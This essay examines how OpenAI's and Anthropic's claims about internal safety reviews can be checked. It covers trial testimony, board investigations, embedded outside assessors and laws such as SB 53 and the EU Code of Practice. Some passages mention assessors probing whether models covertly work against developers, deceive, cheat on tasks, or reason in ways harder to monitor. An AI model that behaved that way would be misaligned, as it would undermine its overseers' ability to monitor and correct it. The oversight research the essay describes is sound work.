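At the trial, Musk's lawyer Molo began the cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said he wasn't, according to DW. Altman told the jury he was an "honest and trustworthy businessperson". Musk owned a competitor and wanted the court to remove Altman, so his lawyers had a strong motive to present disagreements as lies.

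The reporting also gives Altman some support. In a passage that thezvi quoted, Farrow and Marantz wrote that neither of the two collections of internal documents behind their article contained a "smoking gun". They described an accumulation of alleged deceptions, each of which a reader might dismiss on its own. The GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo cases are part of that accumulation, and a critic who already believes Altman has a pattern of deception will tend to assume the worst about each one.

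Altman's best defence is a review by outside lawyers. After he returned to OpenAI, its new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate his firing, and the company published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board fired Altman because trust between him and the board had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security. In their view, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

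Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, were among the directors who joined after the firing. In May 2024 they replied in The Economist to an article there by Toner and McCauley, relying on those findings and rejecting the former directors' account. They wrote that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" on all relevant issues.

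They also answered one of Toner's most quoted complaints, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. They pointed out that ChatGPT had begun as a research project and ran on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable point about the risk of the launch but a weaker one about disclosure. Toner was also not the only director to complain. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" that the launch happened without any communication to it.

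Taylor and Summers could speak with authority about how Altman behaved towards them, but their six months began after the DSB cases and after a crisis that had given him strong reasons to keep directors informed. WilmerHale's lawyers did look at the earlier period. In its summary, OpenAI reported their conclusions about why the board fired Altman and whether it had to, but didn't address whether the DSB had approved the GPT-4 features or what Kwon had said about GPT-4 Turbo. Altman could have misdescribed both without the lawyers concluding that the board had to dismiss him.

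The finding that safety concerns didn't cause Altman's firing can be reconciled with the former directors' testimony. An untrue statement about a safety panel can destroy a director's trust even when the director thinks the product is safe. Robertson and colleagues reported Toner's evidence that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour, including problems with "honesty and candor", and not on any single event. thezvi also dismissed the idea that the board had fired Altman over AI safety.

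Outsiders know WilmerHale's conclusions only from OpenAI's summary. The lawyers briefed directors orally and released no report, an omission that thezvi criticised. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received the briefings. An anonymous source with direct knowledge of the matter called that "an absolute, outright lie". A list of who attended would settle the disagreement.

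Zilis told the court she was most concerned that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Musk's lawyers represented her, so her evidence isn't neutral. But some OpenAI board members also told Farrow and Marantz that continuing questions about the review might make another investigation necessary.

### Reviews that the evidence supports

Some checks supported the companies. The clearest case is GPT-4 Turbo, which did go through the DSB. Murati confirmed this in the same deposition in which she testified that Altman had misled her about the review, so she had little reason to invent it to protect him. The review took place because she insisted on it after talking to Kwon. Her sworn testimony contradicts the claim by Musk's lawyer that OpenAI released the model unreviewed.

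Microsoft's claim that reviewers had approved its GPT-4 technology before the public release in early 2023 has also held up so far. Shaw later repeated nothing from his denial about India, but he did not withdraw the part about this approval, and Kokotajlo's accusation concerned the test in the previous year. This is weaker support than Murati's testimony, because it shows only that Microsoft did not withdraw its own claim after checking the records again.

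For the SSC, the nearest equivalent is Kolter's testimony about the delays the committee requested. Kolter testified under oath and from first-hand knowledge, so this is much stronger evidence than a statement in a launch post. But Kolter chairs the committee, so the testimony is not independent, and outsiders cannot match the delays to what OpenAI said about particular releases.

Even a confirmed review may not have been demanding. Toner testified that there is no clear-cut way to test AI models for safety, and compared making them to alchemy rather than chemistry. She described the methods of OpenAI's safety board as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. So a director who confirmed in 2022 that the safety board had approved a feature would still have needed to ask how it had decided.

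Checking a current statement in the same way would mean comparing a published sentence about a model with the SAG's recommendation or the SSC's minutes. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations had begun working inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The SAG reviews some of the same subjects, so the assessors could come across evidence that its findings were right or wrong.

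## How directors, employees and outside assessors can check a statement

Helen Toner could check Sam Altman's assurance about the GPT-4 features because the safety panel kept records and she, as a director, could ask for them. A claim is verifiable when someone the claimant doesn't control can compare it with a record. The claim must be specific enough for the record to contradict it, and the person checking it must be free to report a mismatch.

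*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) set out an early version of this idea, calling a claim verifiable if people could use evidence and argument to judge how likely it was to be true. That is a loose standard, since even OpenAI's own launch post is some evidence that a review took place. A record that staff made at the time for internal use is better evidence, because they had less reason to write it with the public in mind.

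Some researchers doubt that anyone can verify AI companies' safety claims yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy, in which developers make specific safety claims and assessors try to verify or falsify them.

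Cotra's objection applies much less to review statements. Someone with the records of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could probably find out in an afternoon whether the group recommended releasing a model, whereas whether the model is safe is a hard scientific question.

### What directors can check

The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) know whether they discussed a model. They can also demand reports from management, so they could check a system card's description of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation by asking for the recommendation itself.

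That check works only if a director thinks to ask. A director who hears that the SAG was comfortable with a launch may never find out that a member objected.

Directors also have reasons to keep quiet about what they find. They share responsibility for the launches they oversee, and most SSC members have duties to the company as well as to the nonprofit. They can raise a false statement with the board and press for a correction, but contradicting a launch post in public is a much bigger step. Toner gave her account after she had left the board, and Kolter described the committee's delays in court. So directors' silence is weak evidence that a statement is true.

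### What employees can check

The Preparedness Framework gives OpenAI's staff a right that outsiders lack, to a summary of a model's test results and of the SAG's recommendation.

That would be enough to clear up the ambiguity in the Astra system card, because an employee who read the summary could see whether the SAG had recommended a full public launch or something narrower.

The right also makes a false statement riskier to publish, even if few people exercise it. Any colleague might ask for the summary, and someone at OpenAI who had invented a recommendation would then have to falsify the summary too or refuse to hand it over. This is one reason to believe OpenAI's specific claims about the SAG.

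OpenAI doesn't promise that the summary will include the date of the recommendation, any dissent, or leadership's reasons for accepting or rejecting the advice. The right doesn't cover any of the SSC's work. OpenAI can also withhold highly sensitive information, and it probably has the most such information about its most dangerous models.

An employee who spots a mismatch can report it under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to track and investigate such reports and to correct any breach it confirms, but the company is then investigating itself. Some laws protect staff who go to the authorities instead. Both routes depend on employees believing they won't lose their jobs for speaking up.

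### The dismissal of three safety researchers

That belief weakened in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

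The three gave their side in the letter they sent to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, another body that they said had responsibility for overseeing safety at OpenAI. Each had a different story:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The letter says that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies as the investigation went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood. Korbak told reporters that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR.
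- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he discussed this with board members and executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked for it to be removed, and the IT department had failed to do so. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

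Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have found real breaches of its written policies even if the three were doing what their colleagues had treated as normal. Outsiders can't tell how serious the breaches were, because OpenAI hasn't published its investigation and the letter comes from people defending their reputations.

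The case matters to anyone hoping that staff would expose a false statement about a release review, although the letter doesn't allege that OpenAI made one or punished anyone for exposing one. Korbak and Wang were among the people best placed to know whether reviewers had received all the relevant information. Korbak had worked on why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and OpenAI's system card for Astra doesn't report what the SAG thought of that problem. Wang had helped lead the programme that writes OpenAI's safety cases.

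Whatever OpenAI's motives, colleagues who saw Korbak lose his job partly over his dealings with METR have a reason to be careful with outside assessors. Even an honest employee who doesn't fear retaliation may stay silent if they are unsure which conversations the rules allow.

The three asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to honour its promise to embed outside assessors. They worried that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR or to give assessors much less access. OpenAI continued to work with METR, but whether it reduced assessors' access is disputed.

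### How OpenAI came to embed outside assessors

OpenAI had used outside testers for years on stricter terms. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed the company's written approval before publishing. Its sample contract treated results from unreleased models, and the contract's own terms, as confidential. OpenAI offered every tester payment that did not depend on the results, and some declined it.

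One of those projects produced a better public record than any of OpenAI's statements about the SAG. Before releasing gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its method for estimating the worst an attacker could do with them. It then published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. Its system cards contain no similar list of what the SAG asked for.

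After the Hugging Face break-in, the debate turned to embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host them, and OpenAI's Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

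GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* the same month. The paper recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns. OpenAI published its own principles a day later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that they included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor published them. That is sensible for a security flaw, but it can also delay publication of a finding until after the launch it concerns.

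### The four assessors

OpenAI's first four embedded assessors each cover a different subject. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the company's description of each project. Two of the assessors published their own terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it is assessing | Access |
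|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and training data, test results, monitoring systems, and some staff |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own tools |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
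| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |

The assessments are narrow but serious. Apollo is sending six people for four months. METR may set its own priorities within the run it is studying, and also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors. Transluce has a six-week pilot starting in early December and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

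Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied on X that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that the industry had no standards for embedded assessments yet and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time.

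Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot as valuable, voluntary work with credible partners, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, since the terms are better than those OpenAI published in 2025 but worse than those Altman offered in September.

### Talking to staff

Staff could tell an assessor things that test results don't show, such as whether the SAG had enough time, but Apollo's terms make that difficult. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can ask to speak to more people, but OpenAI then knows whom they want to talk to.

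Apollo also can't publish what it learns in these discussions unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule protects OpenAI against rumour and helps readers, because an attestation commits the company to a fact, unlike an informal remark. But if an employee told Apollo that the SAG had opposed a launch, Apollo could publish the claim only with documents to prove it or confirmation from OpenAI.

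The lack of Slack access matters for the same reason. Ilya Sutskever's 2023 memo on Altman relied on screenshots a colleague gave him. An assessor who can't see internal messages and needs permission to talk to most staff is unlikely to find similar evidence.

The rules at least make clear what staff may and may not do, which the three dismissed researchers had asked for, but OpenAI made the rules strict.

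### Disputes, publication and conflicts of interest

Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, and then to executives and the SSC. Transluce can also take a concern straight to the SSC.

It decides what its report says, but OpenAI will see the text first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo has similar terms and says OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Both can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. This is a serious gap because outsiders know least about those models.

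The SSC, however, will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This may be the most useful term in the agreement for checking reviews, because it gives the directors evidence that management hasn't summarised. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed a kind of deception, the committee could re-examine what the SAG had told it about those tests.

The four assessors differ in how independent they are. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and had to approve the staff Transluce sent. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. Refusing the offer showed some independence, but most auditors would hesitate to take on a client that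 had recently tried to buy them. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

### Whether assessors can see the SAG's records

Neither OpenAI nor the assessors have listed SAG or SSC records among the things the assessors may see. OpenAI said the first assessments would focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so model releases aren't their main subject.

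The assessors will still see some of the material behind a review. Transluce's access includes safety case documents, and METR will read monitoring records that may or may not have reached the SAG. They could discover that a safeguard works worse than OpenAI has claimed. But to know whether the SAG had been misled, they would also need its papers, to see what it had read.

If OpenAI writes in a press release next year that outside assessors examined a model's safeguards and that the SAG recommended its release, many readers will assume that the assessors confirmed the recommendation. Under the present terms, the assessors could confirm only facts about the model.

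### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has given outsiders more access to its internal reasoning, and for longer. METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. For the first review, a pilot in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

For its February 2026 report, Anthropic gave METR more access. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, got answers to more than two dozen questions, and saw a draft of an internal review of the report. No outside evaluator is known to have come closer to seeing a developer's own review of its safety case. But METR saw only a draft, and it was judging the risk, not checking whether Anthropic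 had described the review accurately.

The next report, in August, led to two very different reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic's feedback.

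METR's other review was part of a much deeper study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the study lasted 11 weeks and used internal data on released and unreleased models, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

This time Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had to leave out. Readers can therefore see how much is missing, but they can't judge the reasoning for themselves.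 That matters because, as Lorica noted, METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

### A public claim compared with the private version

The same work produced a rare published comparison of a developer's public and private statements, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two.

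METR calculated from one of Anthropic's own indicators that the speed-up was 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence wasn't false, and Anthropic had some grounds for it because it suspected its estimate was too high, but it sounded surer than the private version. The difference was also relevant to a safety judgement. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

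METR found this gap because it had both versions of the report and the right to publish a disagreement. An outsider could hardly have found it by reading the public report more carefully. The public learned of the gap about three months after the report came out, whereas the false account of the GPT-4 features took more than two years to surface. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the comparison to be published, but the check depended heavily on its permission.

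In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The announcement covers assessments of models and safety practices. Checking whether Anthropic had properly briefed its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before a release would be a separate task and would require the trustees' papers and cooperation.

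### Google's part in a METR pilot

Google has taken part in a more limited exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public details could appear in a joint public report.

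METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of following particular releases. That suits the risks from models that only staff use, but it doesn't show whether Google's review body accepted the safety case for a given Gemini model before launch, which is what Google would claim if it published a review statement.

### Which questions each checker can answer

No single checker can answer all three questions about a review and also tell the public freely.

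| Checker | Did the review happen? | Was the body properly informed? | Could its view have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSC members | Yes | In part; they know what they saw, but not what management left out | Yes; they know whether they asked for a delay and got it |
| OpenAI staff | Yes for the SAG, through the summary; no for the SSC | Only staff who know the underlying evidence | In part; they can compare the advice with the launch |
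| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Not with the access announced so far | In part; they can find flaws in the evidence | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Not usually, though it once saw a draft internal review | In part; it can compare private and public versions | No |
| METR in the pilot with Google | No | In part, for the company as a whole | No |

Directors and employees can learn whether a review took place, but they owe the company confidentiality and have the most to lose by speaking. Outside assessors have won the right to publish, but they don't examine whether the review took place.

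Checking whether an oversight body was properly informed takes both an assessor who finds a flaw and a director who remembers whether anyone mentioned it. Sending unredacted findings to the SSC makes this check possible at OpenAI for the first time. The public would learn the result only if the directors chose to speak or OpenAI let the assessor publish.

An easier check is already possible, because Transluce can ask OpenAI for more documents. It could request the SAG's dated recommendation on Astra and compare it with the sentence in the system card. Transluce has promised to report what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, so a refusal would also be public.

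## Legal duties to tell the truth about release reviews

Transluce can ask OpenAI for the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG) recommendation on Astra, but OpenAI can refuse. Public authorities can demand documents, and some can punish a developer that gives a false account of a review. The table lists the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rules and status | Who owes the duty | What they must say, and to whom | What counts as false | Who enforces it, and the maximum penalty |
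|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | A framework and a report on each new model, to the public; summaries of risks from internal use, to the state | A materially false or misleading statement, unless made reasonably and in good faith | State attorney general; $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, with fines since August 2026 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A framework and model reports, to the EU's AI Office | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to official requests | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
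| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A framework, to the public; serious incidents, to the state | False statements about these matters | State attorney general; $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| Agreements with California and Delaware, since October 2025 | OpenAI | Advance notice of certain governance changes, to the attorneys general | Material inaccuracy in what OpenAI told them | The two attorneys general; no fixed penalty |
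| US securities law, in force | Companies that sell shares, and some of the people involved | Material facts, to investors | An untrue statement of a material fact, or a misleading omission | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); damages and fines |
| State consumer law, such as Florida's, in force | Businesses in general | Nothing specific | Deceptive claims | State attorney general; in Florida, up to $10,000 per violation |

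Of these rules, only OpenAI's agreements with the two states require a developer to get an independent body's consent before a release. Most of the others let the developer choose its own process but forbid it to lie about that process.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

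A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out these reviews. The company chooses the reviewers, and could lawfully give the whole job to one executive if its framework described this.

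The company must also publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, the report covers the results of the company's risk assessments, any involvement of outside evaluators, and the steps the company took to follow its framework. A system card with this information meets the requirement.

This is the closest California law comes to requiring developers to publish a review statement. If a framework provides for a safety group to make a recommendation before each release, that recommendation is one of the steps, and a system card that left it out would arguably be incomplete. The duty may be one reason OpenAI repeated its sentence about the SAG for all three September launches, although it had written something similar about ChatGPT agent before the law took effect. But the law doesn't require dates, attendance or votes,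 so a single vague sentence would probably satisfy it.

Developers can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions years after the launch.

Under the ban on false statements, no frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make one about whether they are following their framework. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the ban does not cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer must meet both conditions. An employee who copied a sentence about the SAG from the last system card without checking that the group had met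 might be sincere but would have trouble showing that this was reasonable.

Catastrophic risk here means harm on the scale OpenAI uses in its Frontier Governance Framework (more than 50 deaths, for example) from causes such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. So SB 53 probably wouldn't apply if OpenAI falsely claimed that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had reviewed a chatbot's effect on teenagers' mental health.

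A committee analysis for the California Assembly lists the good-faith exception among the bill's amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum, $1 million, would be a very small sum for a company the size of OpenAI or Google, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The prospect of an investigation is probably the stronger deterrent, because the attorney general could then obtain the SAG's written reasoning.

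It is also unclear which of OpenAI's documents the law covers. The law requires a company to follow its "frontier AI framework" and bans it from lying about that framework. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with this law, but the older Preparedness Framework gives the SAG its main role. Because the newer document relies on the older one for details of governance, a prosecutor could argue that the SAG's procedures are part of the framework the law covers. OpenAI could answer that they are voluntary. Even if OpenAI won that argument, a false claim that the SAG had met could still be a false statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk.

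### Whistleblowers under SB 53

An investigation is more likely to start if someone inside the company reports a problem. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, explains that employees may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who finds that the SAG never made a recommendation described in a system card could report this as a suspected violation of SB 53 without showing that the model was dangerous.

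The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include SAG members and the staff who write Safeguards Reports. It may not include someone in communications who drafted the launch post and knew it was wrong, though California's general whistleblower law would probably protect that person if they reported it to a government agency. Independent directors aren't employees, so SSC members would have to rely on their position as directors. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep whoever makes a report informed of progress.

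The list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators or journalists. An employee who told METR about a false review statement would therefore have less protection than one who told the state. After the dismissals at OpenAI in October, that difference may matter to staff who deal with assessors every day.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had its first public test in February 2026, weeks after it took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards against misalignment. The group read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring those safeguards because OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity.

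OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods). OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, though it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and had relied on indirect tests. A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

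The Midas Project answered that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, according to Fortune (2026). Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He said a developer need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The developer can also change the plan if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

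The attorney general's office told Fortune it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, so its reply is not evidence for or against the allegation.

The dispute was about whether OpenAI followed its rules, not about whether a committee had met, but it shows how the good-faith exception could apply to a statement about a review. A company that writes a rule, interprets it and then declares that it has complied can nearly always point to some reading that makes the declaration reasonable. The best evidence against OpenAI would be internal. OpenAI would find it much harder to call its reading reasonable if SAG members had written before the launch that they read the framework as the Midas Project did. If they had instead recorded OpenAI's narrower reading months earlier, the complaint would look weak.

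### New York and federal law

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that New York was still considering its own bill when California acted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 brought it closer to SB 53 and set its start date at 1 January 2027, so it doesn't apply to anything OpenAI wrote about Astra's launch.

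From January, New York's attorney general will be able to sue large developers that fail to file required reports or make false statements. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. An office with its own staff may be more likely than a general prosecutor to notice that a system card and a company's filings don't match. But New York, like California, lets each company design its own review process.

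Congress had not passed a law overriding these state rules by early December 2026. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for proposals for a federal law to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so developers still have to comply with SB 53 unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

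### The EU's Code of Practice

European officials can learn more about a review than the American public can. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 as one way for companies to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act and show it by other means.

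Signatories to the safety chapter agree to define responsibilities for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. They divide these responsibilities across the company, including its board or another suitable independent body. A company could meet this duty without giving the overseers a veto.

Signatories also send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They must use it to justify accepting the remaining risk and to describe how they decided to go ahead, including whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. Saying only that a committee reviewed the release would be a weak response to this requirement. An official could ask who attended and what they read, and the company would risk a fine if it answered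 a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The Office also has to protect confidential information. So if OpenAI gave the Office an accurate account of a brief SAG meeting and published a more flattering one, officials might not be free to publish the accurate one.

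### The agreements between OpenAI and two attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have separate authority over OpenAI because they supervise charities and a nonprofit controls the company. In October 2025, OpenAI made promises so that neither would oppose its restructuring.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds that the SSC can halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee could therefore stop a model that had passed every test in the Preparedness Framework. The agreement also describes the committee's contractual right to approve the corporation's safety and security actions as "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring.

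That phrase is hard to reconcile with the Preparedness Framework, whose appendix gives the SSC only the power to review decisions and demand information. Either the committee already had a power that OpenAI left out of its published rules, or the phrase overstated its power. OpenAI has to give the contract to the attorney general, who can then see which actions need the committee's approval. If releases are among them, OpenAI should have a record of the SSC's consent to each one and could truthfully say in public that the committee "approved" it.

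OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule on motives than directors of most companies. When they deal with safety and security, they may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". A director who voted against delaying a release because the delay would reduce revenue would break that rule. This would be difficult to prove, since the director could give a reason related to the mission, such as getting a useful medical tool to patients sooner.

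By contrast, Anthropic must balance its investors' financial interests against its public benefit purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share offering. Its directors can therefore openly treat lost revenue as a reason not to delay a release.

Both states also made it a condition that the SSC's chair, currently Zico Kolter, be only an observer on the corporation's board and receive the information its directors receive. Kolter could therefore notice if management gave the directors a fuller account of a model than it gave the SSC, but this wouldn't help him detect evidence that management kept from both.

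OpenAI must tell California in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar promise about significant changes in governance. Neither state's terms require OpenAI to report individual reviews or releases that the committee opposed. However, senior executives have agreed to meet with the California office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee have agreed to do so twice a year, so officials can regularly ask about both.

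A false launch post wouldn't automatically breach these terms. The California agreement concerns what OpenAI told the attorney general, which the company said was "true and accurate in all material respects". Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement sets no fine. The state would have a strong case if OpenAI released a model after the SSC had ordered a halt. If OpenAI only exaggerated how carefully the committee had reviewed the model, the state could use the post as evidence that the committee wasn't doing its job, but it would need other evidence too.

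### Securities law and Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration document contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a fact that made it misleading. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, while directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. Buyers can generally recover no more than they lost compared with the offer price, so the duty has little force while the shares trade above that price. This liability covers the final version of the document, and the October filing warned that its contents might change.

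The offering forced Anthropic to disclose details of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) that it had kept private since announcing the trust in 2023. On 7 October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) stated that the trust agreement wasn't public. Two weeks later, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and able to block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Anthropic filed the agreement as an exhibit on 26 October.

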